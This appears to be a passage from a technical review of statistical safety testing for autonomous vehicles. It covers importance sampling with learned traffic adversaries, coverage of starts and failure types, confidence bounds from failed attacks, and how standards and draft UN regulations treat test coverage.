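| System | Random starts, median (range) | Predicted starts, median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the median humanoid, this reduced the search from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. When the tester chose from a tenth as many candidates each time, the medians rose to 23 runs for the car and 173 for the humanoid, still far fewer than random search needed.

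They also tried the simpler method of replaying the starts that had caused failures during training. For the median humanoid, this took about 10,000 runs. But one humanoid had learned to handle all of those starts while still failing from others, so replaying them found no failures. An old list of failures can therefore make an updated system look safe.

The driving result has limited relevance to new traffic positions because the car drove alone. Each starting condition was a track shape described by 12 numbers, and a failure was a collision with a wall. A network's success at recognising dangerous bends does not show that it could recognise dangerous arrangements of vehicles, although a tester could train a network for that task in the same way, using records of traffic simulations.

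### How many runs the risky starts should get

To estimate a failure rate precisely, a tester shouldn't run only the starts with the highest predictions. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best choice is to sample each start in proportion to

$$p(x)\sqrt{f(x)},$$

where $f(x)$ is its probability of failure. The variance of the estimate depends on the integral of $p(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)$, and this choice of $q$ makes the integral as small as possible. In practice, the tester draws a start from ordinary traffic, keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$ and otherwise draws again. These draws cost almost nothing, because only the starts that the tester keeps need a simulation.

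The square root makes a large difference in the invented example, with the ordinary starts failing 0.01% of the time:

| How the tester divides the runs | Share given to risky starts | Runs needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| As in traffic | 1% | 100% |
| In proportion to $p(x)f(x)$ | 95% | 100% |
| Half and half | 50% | 11% |
| In proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$ | 31% | 10% |

Sampling in proportion to the expected number of failures finds far more failures than ordinary sampling but doesn't estimate the failure rate any more precisely. It leaves only about 47 of 1,000 runs for the ordinary starts, where a single failure would have a very large weight in the estimate. If those starts fail 0.2% of the time, the tester has a 91% chance of seeing no failures in those runs. The best division of runs gives more than two thirds to starts that look safe, which is nearly the opposite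 of what an adversary learns to do.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs it took to have a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three. The number fell from 11,000 to 750 for the car and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. These reductions, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those in the search for a single failure (about 200-fold and 3,100-fold for the median system). This is because an estimate has to represent all the failures, whereas a search can end after finding one.

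The method assumes that weaker versions of the driving system fail in ways related to how the finished one fails. If an update creates a new kind of failure, the network may predict almost no risk where it occurs. The tester will then rarely try those starting positions, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues point out that a network trained on weaker versions tends to overestimate risk, and they suggest running ordinary random tests alongside, which at most doubles the number of tests. But random tests help only if the new failures are common enough for them to find.

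The estimates were still good enough to choose between versions. By the end of the evaluation, random testing had found no failures in 36 of the 50 saved versions of the humanoid, so it couldn't rank those 36. Choosing by the guided estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would choose on average. The versions didn't improve steadily during training, so taking the last one would have been a poor choice.

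### Weighting whole runs

A vehicle that attacks during the run needs a further correction, because its actions are also more harmful than usual. The weight of a run is then

$$W = \frac{p(s_0)}{q(s_0)} \prod_{t=0}^{T} \frac{p(u_t \mid s_t)}{q(u_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $s_0$ is the start, $p(u_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that an ordinary driver would choose action $u_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $q(u_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the adversary chooses it. If ordinary drivers brake hard at some moment once in 1,000 times and the adversary does so half the time, hard braking multiplies the weight by 0.002.

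Most frozen adversaries in this field can't provide these probabilities in a useful form. After training, the cruise-control adversary of Qin and colleagues always picks the same acceleration in the same situation, so every other action has a probability of zero. The weighted estimate therefore leaves out any crash that an ordinary driver could cause with one of those other actions. A tester could make the adversary choose at random between its own action and an ordinary driver's, but would then have to deal with unstable weights.

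The weights become unstable because they multiply at every step. Suppose an ordinary driver chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the adversary chooses one of them 60% of the time. A typical run has a weight of about 0.67 after 20 steps and about 0.02 after 200. The average over all possible runs is still 1, because a few very rare runs have very large weights. A tester who doesn't see one of those runs will usually report a failure rate that is much too low.

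### Attacking only at critical moments

If the adversary behaves like an ordinary driver at a step, that step multiplies the weight by 1 and adds no instability. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) therefore lets selected vehicles attack only at selected moments. It trains a network to set the probability of an attack at each of those moments, with a reward designed to make the weighted estimate as precise as possible.

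Most moments in traffic are harmless and give such a network nothing to learn from. "Dense" reinforcement learning discards them and connects the critical moments to one another, so that the reward at the end of a run is credited to the decisions that mattered. In a separate test, eight cars learned to make a driving system crash. The method discarded 80.5% of runs completely and 99.3% of all steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used all the data, made no progress on the same task.

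In the main experiment on a two-lane motorway, the driving system crashed in 0.321% of the 400 m test runs, compared with 0.0000158% in simulated ordinary traffic. The unweighted crash rate from the tests was about 20,000 times too high, but the weighted rate agreed with the rate in ordinary traffic.

The number of tests needed to get a 90% interval of plus or minus 30% around the estimate fell dramatically:

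| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated motorway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 179,000 times |

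On the tracks, the real car reacted to simulated vehicles. The last two results are less certain than their intervals suggest. The intervals are calculated from the weighted crashes that occurred, so they don't reflect the uncertainty from types of crash that never came up in 117 tests.

The trained traffic also tested a second driving system without further training, again about 1,000 times faster than ordinary traffic. The adversary doesn't have to cause as many failures in the second system for this reuse to work. If it suits that system badly, the weights still make the estimate correct on average, and the tester only needs more runs.

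A more aggressive adversary can also give a worse estimate. In one version, the network learned from runs in which it controlled the attacks, rather than from runs that used a fixed attack rule. The crash rate rose during training, but the resulting tests underestimated the true rate.

### A failure rate for an open-source driving system

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a similar test but choose the attacks by calculation. At each step, for each vehicle, they multiply the probability that a human driver would take each possible action by the probability that the action would lead to a crash, then add up the results. They change the behaviour of only the vehicle with the highest total. They also draw the starts from the model of ordinary traffic, so $p(s_0)/q(s_0)$ is 1.

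The probability of a crash is calculated using a model of a human driver in place of the system under test, so the test concentrates on situations that are dangerous for people. If the software has an unusual fault in a situation that a person would handle easily, the test doesn't make that situation more common, and finding the fault may still take a great many runs.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with junctions and roundabouts, and the other vehicles started differently each time. The estimated crash rate was 0.00301 per mile, or one crash every 330 miles. The rate for human drivers in Michigan is about one every 330,000 miles.

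The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers. Liu and colleagues had adjusted how often the simulated drivers make mistakes until their crashes matched real statistics, so the match is weaker evidence of realism than it looks. The match also doesn't show that the simulated drivers would behave realistically around an automated car that brakes at odd moments.

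The thousandfold difference is large enough that even considerable error in the estimates wouldn't erase it, but it doesn't measure fault. In one crash on the test track, a simulated car ran a red light and Autoware braked too little to avoid it. Autoware also received the exact positions of other vehicles, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by poor perception.

Importance sampling was hardly necessary for a system this unsafe. If each mile is an independent trial, about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would be enough to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. For a system as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take about 10 million miles, so importance sampling could save a great deal of simulation.

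### Adversaries trained to estimate

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train an adversary for estimation from the start. They train it to produce each kind of failure about as often as it occurs among natural failures, rather than to cause as many failures as possible. The adversary always draws its actions from a bell curve, so no action has a probability of zero.

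They compared it with the cross-entropy method and with a sampler trained by reinforcement learning. Each method had 50,000 simulations, and the table shows its average error over ten attempts, with the true rate taken from 10 million ordinary simulations:

| System under test | True failure rate | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum that a controller keeps upright | 0.00196% | −54% | −41% | −4% |
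| IDM car at a crosswalk | 0.00590% | −22% | −26% | −2% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.00223% | −18% | −91% | −5% |
| Ground collision avoidance in a fighter jet | 0.00659% | +63% | −91% | +6% |

The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction, so its estimate was about half the true failure rate, as with the adversary that worked only on the risky starts. The sampler trained by reinforcement learning underestimated the failure rate on all four systems.

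Later work on driving uses diffusion models to cover more kinds of failure. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method in several traffic scenarios. On a measure of how well the sampled failures match the true distribution, the diffusion model scored 0.89 and the cross-entropy method scored 0.64. The cross-entropy method missed two regions where failures were common in one scenario and produced too many failures of a rare type in another.

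The second method Warner and colleagues tried on the commercial truck was also a diffusion model. It repeatedly generates sequences of sensor errors, keeps the most dangerous 30% and learns from those. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could, and the researchers blamed the planner for the other five. The adversary found collisions about 22 times more efficiently, but its collisions all followed a similar pattern. Neither method gave a failure rate for the truck, because the researchers didn't weight the collisions.

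*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) estimates the probability of failure within a chosen set of starting states. It also bounds how far this estimate is likely to be from the true probability after a finite number of runs. A tester could use the bound to decide when to stop running tests.

Companies already use some methods of this kind. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) mentioned *subset simulation*, which divides a rare failure into stages, such as coming within 5 m of another car, then within 1 m, then touching it. If one run in ten gets through each stage, the failure rate is one in 1,000, but the tester never has to wait for an event rarer than one in ten. The practitioners said the main difficulty is the number of quantities that can vary. Computing time is another difficulty. Each attempt by Delecki and colleagues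 used 50,000 simulations, which would take more than 17 days at the half minute per run that Qin and colleagues needed in CARLA.

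## What the tests cover and what they miss

Even an accurate failure rate leaves open which situations the tests examined. Engineers call this coverage, but in work on learned adversaries the word can mean at least three things:

- *coverage of starts*: how much of the range of starting configurations the tests have tried
- *coverage of behaviour*: how much of what other road users could do during a run the tests have tried
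- *coverage of failures*: how many of the system's distinct ways of failing the tests have found.

With an adversary that generalises, testing many starts takes much less work, but each start adds little coverage of behaviour. If the simulator has no randomness and the policy always picks the same action in the same situation, each start produces only one sequence of moves, out of about 3.5 billion possible in a 20-step run of the cruise-control test. The tests may not find any new kinds of failure, since the adversary can cause the same rear-end crash from every start.

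The survey by Corso and colleagues describes coverage measures for the probability of failure, the space of possible disturbances and the set of reachable states, but none that counts ways of failing. It also describes a stopping rule for when nobody knows how many states are reachable. The tester tracks the growth

$$g = \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta |V|},$$

where $C$ is the coverage score and $|V|$ the number of sampled points, and stops when $g$ falls below a threshold. With a frozen adversary, this rule could end the tests too early. Growth falls once the adversary repeats itself, even if a different adversary would still reach new states.

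### One adversary and two kinds of failure

In an invented example, a car using cruise control starts between 10 m and 50 m behind the lead car. If it starts 10 m to 16 m behind, the lead car can cause a crash by braking hard immediately. If it starts 40 m to 42 m behind, the lead car can cause a crash by waiting, then braking just as the software switches from a long-range sensor to a short-range one. At any other starting distance, nothing the lead car can do within the rules leads to a crash.

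A tester trains an adversary on distances from 10 m to 14 m, and it generalises perfectly up to 16 m:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Success rate on training starts (10 m to 14 m) | 100% |
| Success rate on held-out starts (14 m to 16 m) | 100% |
| Success rate over the whole range (10 m to 50 m) | 15% |
| Share of the failing range found | 75% (6 m of 8 m) |
| Kinds of failure found | 1 of 2 |

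The generalisation gap is zero, but the adversary has missed a quarter of the failing range and one of the two faults. The held-out test couldn't have shown this, because the other failure can't happen from any start between 14 m and 16 m. The adversary's 15% is also hard to interpret unless the tester knows that the best possible adversary would reach 20%.

Training on the whole range from 10 m to 50 m might not solve the problem, because only one start in 20 would allow the sensor failure. An adversary that has learned to brake at once would get no reward from those starts until it happened to delay its braking.

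### What a failed attack shows

A counterexample proves that the driving system can fail, at least in the simulator. If an attack doesn't succeed, the system may be safe when traffic starts in those positions, or the adversary may be too weak to find a failure.

A weak adversary can miss failures that a stronger one finds. In *AED*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested D3QN, a driving system trained by reinforcement learning, on a simulated motorway with two attacking cars. They counted only crashes for which the driving system was responsible. An earlier attack method, VDARS, never made the system crash while changing lanes to the right, but an adversary trained with their own method, AED, caused such a crash in every run. A tester who had only the VDARS result could have concluded that the system changes lanes to the right safely.

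When Qiu and colleagues added a third attacking car, AED's success rate for the same kind of crash fell from 100% to 12%, even though the driving system hadn't changed. Coordinating three cars may have been harder to learn, or the extra car may have got in the way.

A tester can still draw a limited conclusion from a series of failed attacks. If an adversary succeeds from a share $p$ of starts, the chance that it fails from all of $n$ random starts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest success rate that fits the result with 95% confidence:

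$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the *rule of three*. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (about 2.996), rounded. After 300 random starts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. Corso and colleagues instead give Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound with $2e^{-2np^2}$ in place of $(1-p)^n$. It is much looser for rare events. With 300 runs without a failure, the limit would be about 7.8%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 18,400 such runs.

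Both limits apply only to this adversary, this version of the software and this distribution of starts. Suppose engineers fix the close-range fault in the invented example, and the frozen adversary then fails to cause a crash from any of 300 random starts. The tester can be 95% confident that the adversary's success rate is below 1%, but a better adversary could still cause a crash from 5% of starts. Extending the test to 30,000 runs without a crash would lower the limit to 0.01% but wouldn't change the better adversary's success rate.

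### Why training settles on one kind of failure

Suppose two attacks are possible from the same start, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 60% of the time. An adversary that chooses the better attack with probability $q$ has an expected success rate of

$$0.9q + 0.6(1-q),$$

which is highest when $q = 1$. The best adversary therefore never uses the other attack. If both attacks work equally well, the reward gives no reason to prefer either, but training still tends to settle on one. Each success makes the attack that produced it more likely, so the adversary tries it more often and has more successes with it. An early lucky run can decide which attack survives.

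Algorithms such as SAC, which add a bonus for varied actions, weaken this effect. In a single choice between the two attacks, the optimal policy under such a bonus favors the stronger one by $e^{(0.9-0.6)/\alpha}$ to 1, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the odds are about 20 to 1, so the weaker attack appears in roughly 5% of runs. But in a full simulation, the adversary can also get the bonus by wobbling in its lane on the way to the same crash.

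AED avoids the competition between attacks by training a separate adversary for each kind of accident:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, receives a description of the simulator and describes accident types, including when the driving system would be at fault.
2. For each type, it writes several reward functions as computer code (six in the example that Qiu and colleagues describe).
3. The researchers train an adversary with each reward, and a person picks the best one from the results and videos.
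4. A further network learns from the recorded runs to prefer the intended accident over other accidents and over crashes that weren't the driving system's fault.
5. The adversary trains with the chosen reward and this network together.

In one case, the intended accident was a left lane change with three attacking cars. With the language model's reward alone, 37% of the recorded runs ended in that accident and 62% in one that didn't count. With the extra network, the 37% rose to 89%.

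The experiments used three accident types: left lane changes, right lane changes and rear-end collisions. These are the success rates on the motorway with two attacking cars:

| Driving system | VDARS, left | VDARS, right | VDARS, rear-end | AED, left | AED, right | AED, rear-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (value iteration) | 34.2% | 39.6% | 2.3% | 100% | 95.0% | 60.6% |
| Planner (robust value iteration) | 61.9% | 11.2% | 1.5% | 100% | 87.8% | 63.9% |
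| D3QN | 25.8% | 0% | 1.9% | 90.0% | 100% | 31.1% |

The comparison favours AED because VDARS trains with a single hand-written reward, so its three rates share the same runs, while AED has a specialised adversary for each rate. On a roundabout, AED's rates were only 0% to 24%, and VDARS did better in four of the 18 comparisons. The largest difference was in rear-end collisions with the robust planner, where VDARS reached 13.9% and AED 3.3%.

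In the table, VDARS caused all three types of failure against both planners, but Qiu and colleagues report that it typically found one or two, while AED found nearly all three. The difference comes from the scoring, which gives one point for the most common type and adds each other type's share of the failures. Against the first planner, the average rates imply a score of about 1.5 for VDARS: 1 for right lane changes, 0.45 for left ones and 0.03 for rear-end collisions. The score depends heavily on how evenly the failures are spread across the three types, and it would not count a fourth type that nobody had thought of.

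AED improves coverage of failures. Qiu and colleagues don't describe the traffic's starting positions, so it is unclear how far each specialist would generalise to new ones.

*Quality-diversity search* keeps an archive of attacks instead of a single best one. The tester divides the possible failures into cells, for example by impact speed and by which side of the car was hit. The search makes new attacks by altering old ones, compares each new attack only with the one already in its cell, and keeps the better of the two. The archive can therefore hold both a mild side impact and a severe rear-end crash. In the invented example, if the starting distance were divided into 20 cells of 2 m, the archive would keep an adversary that works only from 41 m.

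The archive grows quickly with the number of features. Four features with ten divisions each make 10,000 cells. At half a minute per simulation, filling them would take about three and a half days even if every run produced a failure in an empty cell. The tester also has to choose the features. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *RCG* that such methods depend on hand-made measures that are hard to carry over to other settings. The bonus for unfamiliar paths in stress testing also depends on a chosen measure of how paths differ.

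Stoler and colleagues use real crashes as a guide instead. They selected about 144 crashes from roughly 1,000 surveillance videos and labelled the manoeuvres of 385 road users. They judged 117 of the manoeuvres unsafe, and in 83 of those (71%) the road user neither braked nor swerved. An adversary rewarded for closing in on its target may never learn to imitate a driver who fails to react. The 71% can't be applied to crashes in general, because the researchers left out unavoidable collisions and videos with too little context. But it shows that tests need to cover passive mistakes as well as attacks.

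### Choosing starts without a learned adversary

A tester can cover the range of starts without machine learning by spacing them evenly. Starts 2 m apart will hit every failing band at least 2 m wide. In the invented example, 20 evenly spaced starts are enough to reach both failing bands. With 20 random starts, there would be a 36% chance of missing the band from 40 m to 42 m, and it would take 59 random starts to bring that chance below 5%.

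Even spacing becomes very expensive as the number of vehicles grows. Suppose each vehicle adds two variables, distance and speed, and the tester tries five values of each. *Pairwise testing* reduces the cost by requiring only that every pair of values from any two variables appears together in at least one run:

| Other vehicles | Variables | Runs for every combination | Runs for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
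| 1 | 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 4 | 625 | 25 |
| 3 | 6 | 15,625 | 25 |
| 4 | 8 | 390,625 | 50 or fewer |

At half a minute per run, testing every combination would take more than five days for three vehicles and about four and a half months for four. Pairwise testing can cover every pair for up to 18 vehicles in 50 runs, or about 25 minutes.

Reducing the tests to 25 runs means they can miss failures that need three conditions at once, such as a crash that requires a short distance, a slow lead car and another car blocking the next lane at a particular point. Any three of the six variables have 125 possible combinations of values, and 25 runs can include at most 25 of them. A failure that depends on one such combination therefore has at least an 80% chance of being missed.

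Neither method determines what the other vehicles do after the start, so the tester still needs a script, a search or an adversary. A frozen adversary can control those vehicles from each of a set of evenly spaced starts. It needs as many runs as any other fixed opponent, but the tester doesn't have to do a separate search at each start. Qin and colleagues took about 1.9 hours to train their adversary in the cruise-control test. At that rate, training a new adversary for each of 15,625 starts would take more than three years.

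Covering the starting positions well doesn't make up for an adversary that has only one kind of attack. In the invented example, the frozen adversary is run from all 20 evenly spaced starts and causes a crash from 11 m, 13 m and 15 m. It doesn't cause one from 41 m, although a crash is possible there.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Regulators care about coverage because they have to decide whether a manufacturer has tested enough. Under UN Regulation 157, an automated lane-keeping system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", but the regulation doesn't specify the parameters of its three example scenarios in detail. De Gelder and Op den Camp found in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* that the choice of parameters significantly affects the assessment. Two manufacturers could therefore both test a cut-in and get different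 results because they described its start differently.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because the designers didn't foresee a situation. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and its goal is for developers to reduce both known and unknown hazards. A counterexample is valuable because it turns an unknown hazard into a known one, but it doesn't show how many unknown hazards remain.

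The French transport ministry's DGITM (2023) asks how a small set of scenarios, chosen regardless of how often they occur, can be consistent with a safety argument that weights events by their probability. Counterexamples from an adversary have the same problem, and only the weighting methods used to estimate failure rates can resolve it. In a second document, the DGITM (2023) says that a catalogue of scenarios should include reasonably foreseeable unsafe behaviour by other road users, such as driving the wrong way. So a tester shouldn't reject a counterexample just because the adversary broke a traffic law.

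ISO 34502, as published by BSI, gives guidance on scenario-based safety evaluation, but it covers only limited-access highways, which excludes adversaries at crosswalks and ordinary junctions. A companion standard, also published by BSI, describes how to evaluate test cases by their frequency, criticality and complexity, and by their coverage of the system's requirements and *operational design domain* (ODD). The ODD is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer says its system can drive, such as motorways in dry weather.

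*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes coverage of this domain from coverage of the driving data behind the scenarios. A database can represent every recorded drive well and still contain no snow scenarios because nobody recorded a drive in snow. The starting ranges in adversary experiments are usually much narrower than either the domain or the driving data. Testing with five numbers drawn at a single simulated crosswalk provides little evidence about other crosswalks, and even less about a whole city.

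The new UN rules for fully automated driving refer to coverage directly, but they aren't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) described them as draft Regulation No. 185 in its notification of 30 July 2026. They will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object by late January 2027.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs of the regulation. The company sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading. Manufacturers must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they used to decide that their tests cover the domain reasonably well, including its boundaries. They must also describe how they identified normal, critical and failure situations. Assessors then judge the combined coverage of simulation, track tests and road tests.

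The quoted passages set no numerical target. Foretellix calls reasonable coverage a pass/fail criterion, while Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on other evidence. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that evidence consists of the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) and monitoring of vehicles in use. These accounts are compatible, because an assessor can reject a safety case for poor coverage without applying a fixed threshold.

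An annex to the draft says coverage can apply both to the scenarios used as test inputs and to the abilities the driving system demonstrates. Varying the traffic's starting positions and the adversary's behaviour can add to coverage of the inputs. AED and quality-diversity search are designed to find more kinds of failure, which neither type of coverage counts.

The European Commission proposed judging coverage by the operating environment, the system's abilities, the types of scenario and compliance with road rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). A footnote adds that no single item is enough. By this standard, testing 1,000 starting positions for the same cut-in would add detail within one type of scenario but wouldn't cover any others. The guidance was still a draft, due before a UN working party in September 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance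 and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

A reusable adversary would fit better with a proposal from the engineering association SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It would let assessors ask manufacturers for further tests with different initial conditions or parameter ranges. A manufacturer with a frozen adversary could immediately run it from starts the assessor picks. The manufacturer wouldn't know these starts in advance, so they would also serve as a held-out test.

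All this evidence depends on the simulator. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes criteria for accepting results from virtual toolchains, and guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, has an appendix on assessing the toolchains' credibility. In June 2026, a proposed amendment to the parallel global rules would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to another entry in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

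A simulator's credibility matters even more with a learned adversary than with random tests. If the simulator gets tyre grip wrong only in rare sideways slides, random tests will seldom be affected. But if those slides produce crashes, the adversary's reward will train it to cause them. A tester can check for this by repeating a sample of the counterexamples in a more detailed simulator or on a track.

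### Testing each new version of the software

Developers usually want to know whether an update has made their system better or worse, and a frozen adversary is well suited to testing this. Every version faces the same opponent, and each test can start from the same positions. Unlike a recorded list of moves, the adversary can also adjust when an update changes how the car drives.

Using the same starts makes the comparison much more precise. In this invented example, a tester runs an adversary against two versions from the same 300 starts:

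| | New version fails | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 40 | 20 |
| Old version passes | 5 | 235 |

The failure rate falls from 20% to 15%. If the tester had used two separate random samples of 300 starts, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about −1 to 11 points, so the update might have made no difference. When both versions run from the same 300 starts, the comparison depends only on the 25 starts where the result changed. Of these, 20 went from fail to pass and 5 went from pass to fail. If the update had made no difference overall, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of only 0.4%. This calculation assumes that the simulator has no randomness. If it does, the tester should run the old version twice to see how many results change by chance.

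The table also lists five starting positions from which the update introduced a failure. They don't show up in the overall improvement, but they are probably the most useful result for the engineers, who can replay each one and look for the cause.

The same results are poor evidence of coverage in a safety case. Once developers have used an adversary to improve their software, its success rate no longer shows how the software would cope with other adversaries. For example, the driving system that Doreste and colleagues retrained escaped their frozen adversary by slowing to the minimum speed, which may not work against a car that cuts in from the side or approaches from behind. Reusing the same 300 starting positions causes a similar problem, since developers can gradually tune the software to them.

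Choosing new random starting positions for each release would solve the problem of reused positions, but the system would still face a familiar adversary. To address that, the tester also needs to train new adversaries against the updated system, at least from a sample of starting positions.
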